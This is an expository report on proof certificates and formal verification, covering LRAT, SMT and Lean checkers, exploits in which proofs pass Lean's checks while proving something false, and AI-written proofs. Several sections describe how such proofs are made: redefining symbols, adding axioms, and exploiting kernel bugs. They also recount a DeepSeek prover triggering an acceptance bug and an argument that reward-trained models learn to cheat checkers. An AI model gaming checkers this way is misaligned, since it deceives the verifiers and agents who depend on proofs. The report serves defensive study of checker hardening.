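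Proving a checker correct no longer makes it slow. Philipp had AI agents write a checker in Rust and prove it correct. On proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, it ran as fast as the fastest unverified checker on one processor thread. The definition of what the checker must establish takes only 26 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle.

### Proof traces from SMT solvers

SAT formulas have no numbers, so a solver can handle prices only if someone encodes them bit by bit. SMT solvers add arithmetic, functions and data types. Suppose the cheapest flight costs 900 euros and the cheapest hotel 1,200, while the family's limit is 2,000:

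f ≥ 900,  h ≥ 1200,  f + h ≤ 2000

To show that these conflict, the certificate lists a multiplier for each inequality, here 1, 1 and 1. The checker multiplies, adds the first two to get f + h ≥ 2100, and compares this with the limit. The step contributes the clause

¬(f ≥ 900) ∨ ¬(h ≥ 1200) ∨ ¬(f + h ≤ 2000)

which is true whatever *f* and *h* are. From there the proof continues as in the hotel example, until it reaches the empty clause.

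Each kind of reasoning needs its own rules, so a proof format can have many. Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Lean-SMT*, count more than 662 in CPC, the native format of the solver cvc5. A proof in Alethe, a format meant for several solvers, lists assumptions from the problem and then steps. Each step gives a clause, the name of a rule and the earlier steps it uses. Beyond software, *PICID* (2025), a tool for proving properties of neural networks, also writes its proofs in Alethe.

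The weak point of these formats is unexplained steps. Solvers simplify a problem heavily before solving it, and often record the result without the reasons. Some gaps are easy to fill. If a proof concludes *a* = *c* from *a* = *b* and *c* = *b*, a program can add the missing step that turns *c* = *b* into *b* = *c*. But according to *Alethe* (2021), filling in a coarse step can, in the extreme case, be as hard as solving an SMT problem, so there is no way to predict how much computation a verifier that attempts it will need.

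Other checkers skip such steps. According to Philipp, Carcara, a widely used checker for Alethe, is one of them. That may be acceptable to an engineer testing a solver, but an agent checking a stranger's proof has to trust the stranger's solver for any step the checker skips.

Philipp gave the solver z3 a certificate format that marks unexplained steps as holes, which always fail their check. The checker traces which steps the final contradiction depends on and requires only those to pass, so a certificate with holes elsewhere can still pass. In tests on 20 Rust programs, z3 answered 3,726 queries, and Philipp's checkers certified every answer. Checking took 1,345 seconds, about as long as verifying the programs had taken.

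These results are weak evidence about other software, because Philipp built the format for this kind of query and the 20 programs were tutorial examples, probes that an AI agent had written, and the three checkers themselves. The wider range also requires a longer definition of correctness, which grows from 26 lines for LRAT to 489, and more Rust code, which grows from 7,677 lines to 45,908, including proofs.

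### Proof terms in Lean and Rocq

Lean and Rocq treat every statement as a type, and a proof as a value of that type. A function that turns any proof of *p* into a proof of *q* has the type *p* → *q*, and is a proof that *p* implies *q*. They therefore check a proof much as a compiler checks that a function declared to return a number does return one.

Here is a very small theorem in Lean. It states that if a proposition *p* holds, then *p* holds:

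```
theorem keep (p : Prop) (h : p) : p := by
  exact h
```

The name *h* stands for a given proof of *p*. The word `by` introduces instructions for building the proof. Lean follows them and produces a proof term:

```
fun (p : Prop) (h : p) => h
```

This is a function that takes a proposition and a proof of it, and returns the proof. The kernel infers the function's type. Since *h* has type *p*, the whole term has type ∀ (p : Prop), p → p, which is the theorem. If the theorem's conclusion were some other proposition *q*, the kernel would reject the term because *h* has type *p* instead of *q*.

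To let other programs check the proof, Lean can export it to a file. In the plain-text format that Reservoir's *A simple declaration exporter for Lean 4* describes, the theorem looks like this:

```
1 #NS 0 keep
2 #NS 0 p
3 #NS 0 h
0 #ES 0
1 #EV 0
2 #EV 1
3 #EP #BD 3 1 2
4 #EP #BD 2 0 3
5 #EL #BD 3 1 1
6 #EL #BD 2 0 5
#DEF 1 4 6
```

The first three lines number the names. The next seven number the expressions, starting again from 0, and each expression can use earlier ones. Expression 0 is Prop, the type of all propositions. `#EV 0` refers to the nearest enclosing variable and `#EV 1` to the next one out. Expressions 3 and 4 build the statement with "for all" (`#EP`), and 5 and 6 build the function (`#EL`). The last line declares that the item with name 1 has expression 4 as its type and expression 6 as its proof.

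A checker reads the file from top to bottom. For each theorem, it computes the type of the proof and compares it with the stated type. It also checks any new data types the file defines. It can then print the theorem in readable form so the receiver can compare it with the agreed specification. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write such checkers, explains that nobody has to trust the exporter, because the checker examines all of the exporter's output.

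An export also lets the receiver check a proof without running the sender's code, because it contains only the finished terms. Checking a Lean source file can run that code, since the instructions after `by` can call programs the sender wrote.

Lean's export format has been less stable than LRAT. In 2021, before Lean 4 had an exporter, Mario Carneiro suggested on the Lean community's chat that the input routine of one existing checker could serve as a de facto specification (Zulip Chat Archive, 2021). In December 2025 the text format broke because mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, had started to use names with spaces. Chris Bailey, who develops the checker nanoda, described the problem and planned to move to JSON (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). The exporter now writes JSON, one object per line (*Export format*). Reservoir, Lean's package registry, lists 51 versions of the exporter, tied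 to particular releases of Lean. Two agents that exchange Lean proofs therefore have to agree on a version, and also on which axioms a proof may use.

Checking time is harder to predict for Lean proofs than for LRAT proofs. Lean's kernel treats 2 + 2 and 4 as the same expression because it can compute one from the other, so a short proof can require a long calculation. Checking time also depends on how the prover found the proof. *Flex* (2026) compared three ways of generating Lean proofs for the same logical constraints. The two based on general search produced terms 40% deeper than the direct construction did, and the kernel took 2.5 and 3.7 times as long to check them.

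Metamath, designed by Norman Megill in the 1990s, has about the smallest checker possible. A complete one fits in a few hundred lines of Python. Its main rule is substitution, in which the checker replaces the variables in an earlier statement with expressions and confirms that the result is what the proof needs. But Metamath never does calculations, so a proof has to spell out even the arithmetic that Lean's kernel would do by itself.

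### What independent checkers need for mathlib

*Lean4Lean* (2024) argues that testing alone won't make a kernel trustworthy, because soundness bugs tend to be where the developer didn't think to look. It recommends writing the kernel again independently, which many people have now done. In February 2026, Joachim Breitner announced that the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests and times Lean checkers, had five (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress* now lists 36, written in languages from Rust and Haskell to COBOL. The site runs them on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs, plus some borderline cases.

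The largest test is mathlib, whose export takes up 5.9 gigabytes and 112.1 million lines. These are some of the results in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*:

| Checker | Language | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 63 s | 5.0 GB |
| kefir | Rust | 5.7 min | 2.5 GB |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB |
| official kernel | C++ | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB |
| lean4lean | Lean | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB |
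| tenet-hs | Haskell | 53.5 min | 11.5 GB |

The Arena calculates the times by counting processor instructions and dividing by a fixed rate of six billion a second, so they don't depend on the machine or on how many threads a checker uses. Of the 36 checkers, 25 accept mathlib, five decline the test, three run out of time, one crashes, and two wrongly reject the library.

An agent would rarely need to send all of mathlib, since the exporter can extract a single theorem and its dependencies. Even a very large proof is manageable. The Arena includes a 1.5-gigabyte export on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow, which the official kernel checks in 11.2 minutes and nano-lean in about 16 seconds.

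Small files can be a bigger problem. One 111-kilobyte test takes the official kernel 14 seconds, but kiota, a kernel written from scratch in Rust, needs 6 milliseconds. A verifier can protect itself with a time limit, but two honest verifiers with different checkers might then disagree about the same valid proof. To avoid this, they would have to agree on the checker as well as the limit.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"* describes a Lean kernel that runs on the Ethereum blockchain's virtual machine, which meters every operation, so anyone can repeat a check and get the same measurement. The kernel isn't ready for general use, since it declines 44 of the 150 valid proofs and its code exceeds Ethereum's current size limit for a program.

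Some of the 36 checkers are also not independent of each other. Kefir appears twice, once compiled for a different platform. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. Two agents that want a second check should choose checkers with separate origins, such as the official kernel and nanoda.

### Comparing and translating

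The table shows the three families. Philipp measured the checkers for LRAT and SMT, and the Lean figures come from the Arena. The proofs differ too much for the times to be compared directly.

| | LRAT | SMT certificates from z3 | Lean proof terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can express | Finite combinations of yes-or-no choices | Also arithmetic, functions and data types | Almost all of mathematics |
| Size of checker | 7,677 lines of Rust, including proofs | 45,908 lines of Rust, including proofs | 61.6 KB of compiled code (evmlean) |
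| Size of proofs | Up to 4.6 GB | 8 steps to refute a = b, p(a), ¬p(b) | 5.9 GB for all of mathlib |
| Checking time | Less than solving, with CaDiCaL | About 0.36 s per query | 63 s to 53.5 min for mathlib |

A prover doesn't have to search for a proof in the format that the verifier accepts. Mohamed and colleagues let cvc5 find a proof and then rebuild it step by step in Lean, so that only Lean's kernel has to be correct. Rebuilding and checking a proof this way is usually less than ten times slower than using an unverified checker. Their tool covers about 200 of cvc5's 662 rules and leaves any step it can't rebuild to the user.

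SMTCoq, a similar tool for Coq, instead checks solver proofs by running a checker inside the proof assistant, and its developers have proved that checker correct. This suits Coq, which computes quickly. But whenever the solver's proof format changes, someone has to repair the correctness proof, whereas Mohamed and colleagues only have to change the translation of the affected step.

Some solvers count solutions, such as the number of packages that meet the family's conditions. *count-catcher* (2026) translates certificates for such counts into Lean theorems. In the median case, this takes about as long as a dedicated checker takes to confirm the count.

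The translation can go wrong because the same formula can mean slightly different things in the two systems. In SMT solvers, every type has at least one member, but in Lean a type can be empty. From "every hotel on the island is quiet", an SMT solver can infer that some hotel on the island is quiet. In Lean this doesn't follow, because the island might have no hotels. Mohamed and colleagues therefore make the translation fail if a step requires a type to have a member and Lean can't establish that it does.

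A step that is safe in one format may also be wrong in another. Let *a* stand for "the price is over 100" and *b* for "the price is under 50", and suppose the formula contains only the clause *a*. In SAT solving, a RAT step may add the clause *b* because no clause contains ¬*b*. But a price cannot be both over 100 and under 50, so a solver that takes the meanings of *a* and *b* into account would find a contradiction and wrongly conclude that the price cannot be over 100. Philipp's SMT format excludes RAT steps for this reason.

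The translation can also change the problem itself. A user may ask an SMT solver to assume *x* = 1, then withdraw that assumption and ask it to assume *x* = 2. Philipp found that a new solver, Sundance, ignored the withdrawal. It reported a contradiction and supplied a proof. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, because *x* = 1 and *x* = 2 do contradict each other, but the user had not asked whether both could hold at once. The verifier should therefore itself derive the formula from the agreed specification, as the receiving machine does in proof-carrying code, and never accept the sender's version.

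Even a checked LRAT proof shows only that a set of clauses is unsatisfiable, and someone still has to show that the clauses express the claim. *Happy Ending* needed separate checks that the shortcuts in its encoding were valid and that its division into cases covered every possibility.

It makes sense for two agents to use the least expressive format that can state their claim, because its checker is smaller and its running time is easier to predict. "No package on this list meets your conditions" needs only an LRAT proof if the conditions are yes-or-no choices, but an SMT proof if they involve adding up prices. To prove "This is the cheapest package", the agency shows a package at price *c*, which the family's agent can check directly, and proves that no package on the list costs less. Philipp's checkers accept certificates of this kind from clingo, a solver for problems written as logical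 rules.

SMT certificates also suit claims about short programs, such as the packet filters, and single actions, such as a booking that must stay within a spending limit. Lean and Rocq are more complex, but they are worth using for claims about every possible run of a complicated system, for example that a negotiation protocol never reveals either side's lowest acceptable price, whatever messages the other side sends.

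## How a proof that passes the checker can still mislead

Suppose the agency's agent sends a Lean proof that its negotiation protocol never reveals either side's lowest acceptable price. The family's agent opens the file in Lean, which reports no errors. That is normally enough for mathematicians checking their own work, but not for the family's agent, because Lean's everyday tools are designed for users who want a correct proof and have nothing to gain from a fake one.

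In a discussion started by Hanson (2026), *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, Lean developer Henrik Böving described everyday Lean as a fast path that cuts corners because it assumes a well-intentioned user. It has severe problems against a hostile user. Separate checking tools have to deal with these problems, which Böving thinks are probably unfixable or very hard to fix. Lean's manual likewise distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

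### A different statement from the one agreed

*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines the symbol + on natural numbers to mean multiplication. The second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. Under the new definition this means 1 × 0 = 0, which is true, so the kernel correctly accepts it. lean4checker, which reruns the kernel on Lean's compiled output, also accepts it, and Lean displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0".

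A travel agency could do the same with ≤ by redefining it to hold between any two numbers. It could then prove that 5,000 ≤ 2,000, and that every package is within the family's budget. The faulty benchmark statements in the Lean audit were accidents, but here the prover chooses the misleading definition and can hide it anywhere in the thousands of lines it sends.

A prover can also add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary proofs need at most three standard ones. A prover could even add the claim itself as an axiom and derive it in one step. Extra axioms can legitimately stand in for, for example, an earlier result that is too hard to formalise. But in a December 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Rute says he thinks each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, though Niels Voss warned in the discussion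 of Rute's proposal that code in the sender's file can change what the list shows.

Lean lets a proof run compiled code and accept the result as true, and each use adds an axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows how this can go wrong. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. If the starting position is astronomically large, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Together, the two results prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

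Lean's editor marked the theorem as proved, although the list of axioms showed the extra one. The kernel was not at fault. Trail of Bits found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the disagreement itself five days after the report.

A bug in Lean can even make a theorem appear to have a proof when the theorem never reached the kernel. In a 2025 case that Rute discusses, DeepSeek's proof-writing model triggered such a bug with an ordinary proof instruction. A model in training tries millions of things and learns to repeat whatever gets a proof accepted, and Rute doesn't attribute the case to any plan to deceive.

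### A mistake in the checker

The kernel worked correctly in all these cases, but kernels have bugs too. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. Lean 4 extended that kernel for speed, adding large-number arithmetic and built-in support for more complicated data types, and the extensions introduced some bugs. In the summer of 2026, people using AI found a series of them.

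The best-known case began on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or multiplying it by three and adding one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive testing had never found an exception. Kumar's proof was wrong, even though it had no gaps and passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker.

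de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how this happened. Leonardo de Moura is Lean's chief architect. The kernel's mistake concerned nested data types, which refer to themselves by way of another type. A family tree is an example, if each person's record contains a list of further records. To process such a type, the kernel builds an auxiliary version of it. Types can have parameters, and a parameter that played no part in the type's contents dropped out of the auxiliary version before the kernel had checked it. A prover could put a meaningless expression in that position and go on to derive a contradiction.

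The part of Lean that reads ordinary source files would have rejected the expression. Kumar's file bypassed that check by using a small program to send the definition straight to the kernel, which Lean allows. Some people suggested forbidding such programs. De Moura thinks this is misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

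Nanoda did check the position that the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression took a field out of a record, nanoda didn't verify the name of the record's type. This bug let through the meaningless expression in Kumar's proof. Jeremy Chen had already reported the problem, and nanoda had a fix a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, but the version that accepted the proof predated the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

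On 28 July 2026, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported it to Lean's developers. They had a fix an hour later and released a corrected version that day. In the release notes, they tell anyone who needs to guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

More bugs followed. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several other mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove a contradiction, which Lean's release notes for 14 September 2026 describe:

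- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and chained the results, so that *a* = *b* and *b* = *c* gave *a* = *c*. But its equality test is cautious and sometimes answers "no" for expressions that are equal. Because of the chaining, an answer could depend on which questions came earlier. An OpenAI agent wrote two false proofs that used this, and nanoda rejected both.
- The kernel's test for whether an expression is a proposition sometimes answered "no" when it should have rejected the expression as malformed. Nanoda made the same mistake. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not.
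- Lean's runtime, the software that supports every running Lean program, counts the references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a proof could make the counter overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Nanoda was safe because it doesn't use Lean's runtime.

On 30 July, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. The bug in the equality test soon became such a case. But the bug in the proposition test supports his doubts, since two separately written checkers shared it.

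Paulson mainly objects that kernels like Lean's contain too much. Isabelle, the proof assistant he helped to create, builds recursive data types and functions from a few basic principles outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. This is slow and tedious work for the developers, and Paulson admits it hasn't made Isabelle immune to bugs. Still, the Collatz bug was in the kind of feature he would move out of the kernel, and he traces several past bugs in Rocq to recursive functions in its kernel.

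### Flaws outside what was proved

A correct proof of the right statement may also cover less of a program than its users assume. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved in Lean that it works. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published in April, the blogger kirancodes described an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent testing the code, a version of Claude, wouldn't learn that it was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it crashes. They ran lean-zip more than 105 million times in about 19 hours.

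They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found two other bugs. The first was in the code that reads archive headers, about which nobody had proved anything. The header of a tiny file can falsely give its size as exabytes, and lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The theorem above wouldn't have ruled this bug out, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can send any file.

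The second bug was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. For *n* close to 2^64, the sum wrapped round to about 23, as the products did in the faulty Linux checker, and the program could write far past the end of the reserved space. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this bug. The proofs were about the program as written in Lean, on the assumption that the runtime would execute it correctly.

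Kirancodes compares this with earlier tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. Those tests found no bugs in its verified optimisation steps but found some in the unverified part that reads the source code. A Lean proof that the calendar program is memory-safe would leave the same gap, because the family's agent runs compiled code. Voss thinks verifying what compiled Lean code does is orders of magnitude harder than checking a Lean proof. The packet filters didn't have this problem, because the proofs were about the machine code itself.

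### Comparing statements and checking in a separate process

In 2025 Rute proposed that Lean should have an official tool for proofs from untrusted sources. It would compare the proved theorem with a reference statement, track axioms, and check exported proofs. Two people had already built prototypes. The official version is now Lean's *Comparator*, which works as follows:

1. The verifier writes the agreed statement in its own file, with the proof left blank, and lists the axioms it permits.
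2. Comparator compiles this file and the prover's file, each in a sandbox that limits what the code can read and change.
3. It exports both results as text.
4. It checks that the two statements match, along with every definition they use.
5. It rejects the proof if it depends on an axiom that isn't on the list.
6. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the verifier wishes, through nanoda.

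Comparing the definitions would catch the redefined addition, because + means something different in the two files. It would also catch a missing theorem. Checking the list of axioms would catch Trail of Bits' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Exporting as text protects the kernel from corrupted data. In January 2026 James Hanson built a number that no legal Lean expression could produce, and Lean's arithmetic produced contradictory results for it. The resulting proof passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, one of the earlier prototypes, because both load Lean's compiled files directly into memory. In Comparator, passing through the text file turned the number into an ordinary one, and the proof failed. SafeVerify had a fix within hours. Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes for 22 July 2026, it could be exploited only if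 the malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect Comparator either.

But a proof passed as text can still exploit a bug in the kernel's logic. When Comparator used only the official kernel, it accepted proofs that used the Collatz bug, and Lean's release notes for 10 August 2026 list a second bug of this kind.

Comparator's guarantee also holds only if the sandbox works and the verifier has not already compiled the prover's file. Code in that file could have altered the verifier's copy of the statement. The family's agent in the opening example made this mistake when it opened the proof in Lean to look at it.

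Statements that leave something for the prover to fill in need extra care. If the agreed statement asks for a yes or no on the Riemann hypothesis, the prover can fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" as its answer and prove that this answer is equivalent to the hypothesis. An agency that has to supply the lowest price could define it as "the lowest price on the list" and never give a number. Comparator accepts such answers, and its documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person.

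### Several checkers, and checkers with proofs

The Collatz proof relied on a different bug in each of the two checkers it passed, and an up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected it. Lean4lean would not have caught it, because it had inherited the official kernel's bug.

A more thorough approach is to prove the checker correct. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean project aims to do this, but as of August its proof didn't cover the kind of data types involved in the Collatz bug. De Moura thinks completing that part would have exposed the bug.

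*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes an earlier project, con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which means that one can interpret all of it as true statements about sets. A contradiction can't have a model, so con-leche can't accept one. It would therefore have rejected the Collatz proof, and no programming mistake in its checking algorithm could change that. The proof doesn't make con-leche slower than the official kernel, since con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions on mathlib.

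This guarantee depends on the set theory being consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean's logic proves exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as standard set theory does with the added assumption that there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinite set. Anyone who accepts that theory has no separate reason to doubt Lean's logic on such statements. They can still doubt the programs, and de Moura classes the Collatz bug as a programming mistake rather than a flaw in the logic.

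The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a kernel bug could have let a flawed proof through. That seems unlikely, since the known bugs need a deliberately constructed input and Breitner had no reason to construct one. A greater risk is that con-leche runs on Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner therefore had an AI translate it into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two languages are unlikely to share a runtime bug, so it would be hard to get a false proof past both checkers.

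Since October, Lean has included a command that checks a project with the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Here is how the main defences would have fared against the failures above:

| Failure | What stops it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Redefined addition | Comparing definitions | lean4checker |
| Fermat "proof" by Trail of Bits | List of permitted axioms | Comparing statements |
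| Hanson's malformed number | Export as text | lean4checker, old SafeVerify |
| Hulin's kernel bug | Checking in a separate process | Checking in the sender's process |
| Collatz "disproof" | Current nanoda | Old nanoda, lean4lean |
| Chained equalities | nanoda | Unpatched official kernel |
| Proposition test | Probably lean4lean | nanoda at the time |
| Overflowing counter | nanoda | Unpatched official kernel |
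| lean-zip's archive reader | A specification that covers it | Any proof checker |
| Memory bug in Lean's runtime | Testing or verifying the runtime | Proofs about the program |

All of this depends on keeping the tools current. A verifier should record which versions accepted a proof and recheck the proof when one of those versions turns out to have had a bug. Lean's developers now track nanoda's updates daily for Comparator's public website.

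Very large proofs are another difficulty. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines, and another recent project has more than 50 million. De Moura says the current way of running external checkers doesn't scale to developments of this size. An agent that receives one may have to rely on fewer checks.

### Do quick fixes make formal proof safe?

One could conclude from the events of 2026 that formal proof doesn't hold up against adversaries. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, from September, describes a $256 bet about this between Max and Thomas, two people who follow Lean. Max wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated proof that passes Comparator but has a flaw that goes undetected for at least 48 hours despite attention from experienced Lean programmers.

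Both expect AI systems to find more bugs and use them to cheat. Max, who has a background in cybersecurity, argues that training by reward consistently produces models that cheat, and that some cheats will be too subtle for reviewers. Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, thinks the reviewers will win. An exported proof is just text, so they can safely examine it in many ways, and a fake tends to fail at least one of these checks. For example, rewriting the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code produces an error at once. Thomas worries more about a small trick hidden in an enormous proof.

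The other reading is that the system worked. The people who found the kernel bugs reported or published them, the developers fixed the Collatz bug in an hour, and verified checkers arrived within three months. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, the Lean community used con-leche to check it. In December, Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly told to.

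For mathematics, the second reading is more convincing. A false proof of a famous conjecture attracts experts, and it does little damage if they need a few days to find the flaw. Kumar used the Collatz proof partly as publicity for a company, and according to Max, anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could find the cheat.

Agents that trade with each other are in a worse position. The Collatz bug was fixed within an hour of being reported, but it had existed before then. The memory bug that kirancodes reported was in every version of Lean 4, and the one that Trail of Bits found was in every stable version up to 4.33.1. Anyone who had discovered either one earlier could have kept quiet and used it. No expert is going to spend 48 hours on a proof about one family's holiday, and the family's agent may pay within seconds of accepting the proof, so fixing the bug the next day won't bring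 the money back.

Con-leche and con-ron should reassure such an agent more than any record of quick repairs, because their proofs also rule out checking mistakes that nobody has found yet. They don't protect the agent from a badly chosen statement or an insecure sandbox.

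## How well AI systems write specifications and proofs

A reliable checker is of little use to the family's agent if the agency's agent can't produce a proof with reasonable effort. Until recently, hardly anyone could. The usual point of comparison is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its code does what its specification requires. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. That is about 435 lines of C per person per year, or roughly two per working day.

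Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change these economics. Language models often produce nonsense, but a checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. Results from 2026 largely support this argument for proofs, but less so for specifications, which have no such checker.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. The project turned these tests into specifications of this form:

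for every input under 64 MB: the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the proofs, Rocq's kernel checked them, and the work took a few weeks. If that means three or four weeks, the project finished about ten entry points a day. A single proof may have taken much longer than a tenth of a day, since agents can work on many at once.

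The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or more than 30 per instruction.

Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat. Where Claude changed the code, the proof applies only to the patched version. Claude couldn't prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

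The guarantee holds within a model of the machine. The model covers single-threaded programs on RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design, with a fixed amount of memory and all library code built into one file. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other processors and load them separately.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder it is to verify programs for the more common x86 processors. One text-comparison routine takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V setup and 316 in the usual Linux library on the x86 processor that Leip's team chose. After about six weeks, the team published a proof covering complete runs of an x86 program. The proof assumes that specific processor and allows the program to crash before its main part begins.

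The absence of crashes is a much weaker property than correct behaviour, so the library project is not directly comparable to seL4. A parser that returned an empty result for every file could be free of crashes, unless an assertion in the test ruled this out. OpenNET describes two stronger results. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python's behaviour.

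That description could itself be wrong, so the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 850 or so programs involved known edge cases.

### From Rust to Lean

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, give a closer view of how people and AI divide the work. They verified cryptographic code, written in the programming language Rust, on which some zkVMs depend. A mistake in this code could invalidate every proof that a zkVM produces. Their pipeline has four stages:

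1. A tool, either Aeneas or Hax, translates the Rust code into Lean. Loops become recursive functions, and arithmetic operations get an explicit failure case for overflow.
2. People write the specification or take it from a library of cryptographic definitions.
3. People and AI provers write the proofs.
4. Lean's kernel checks them.

One of the eight targets is a function that decides how far to shrink a problem in one round of a cryptographic test. In simplified form, it computes

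result = min(current − final, current − next, cap)

where the middle term drops out if there is no next input. In February 2026 Aleph, an AI prover from the company Logical Intelligence, proved that the result never exceeds the cap. It first proved a small lemma: if the code returns the smaller of *a* and *b*, the result is at most *b*. It then worked through the function's subtractions until only that choice was left.

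Aleph also proved that the result never exceeds current − final. The proof assumes that "current" is larger than "final", because the subtraction would otherwise fail. The Lean theorem covers only the case with no next input, but the English description omits this restriction. The general statement is also true but needs its own proof. Four other theorems about the function were still unproved when Klaus and colleagues published their report in May.

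The AI provers were reliable on branches, simple arithmetic and boilerplate. People still had to find loop invariants, choose axioms for outside interfaces and do some of the algebra. One such piece of algebra concerns "folding", which combines the even and odd powers of a polynomial using a number β. For example, folding 3 + 5x with β = 2 gives 3 + 2·5 = 13. The Rust code computes this from two values of the polynomial, modulo a prime number:

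(f(x) + f(−x) + β · (f(x) − f(−x)) / x) / 2

At x = 1 the values are 8 and −2, and the formula gives (6 + 20) / 2 = 13. The identity is simple, but no lemma in mathlib connected the code to the library's definition of folding, so a person had to guide the proof.

The translation from Rust adds to the trusted base. Aeneas couldn't handle the production version of folding, which works for many number types, so Klaus and colleagues rewrote its core as a simpler function. They state that the two versions are equivalent, but the Lean proof covers only the rewritten one. They also note that an independent analysis found cases where Hax's translation behaves differently from the original Rust. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by working on compiled code.

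Their project also suggests that loop invariants are a smaller obstacle than they were in the spring. Parsers and decompressors almost always need loops, so Claude's proofs must contain many invariants.

### What the benchmarks measure

*AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into code, specification and proof. Benchmarks differ in which of these the model has to write. In the largest, the 2025 "vericoding" benchmark, the specification is supplied and the model writes the code and proof. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), it contains more than 12,000 problems in Dafny, Verus and Lean.

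*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the launch results. Between them, the models tested solved 82.2% of the Dafny problems, 44.3% of the Verus problems and 26.8% of the Lean problems. GPT-5, since superseded, solved 17.9% of the Lean problems by itself. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an SMT solver, while a Lean proof has to be more explicit.

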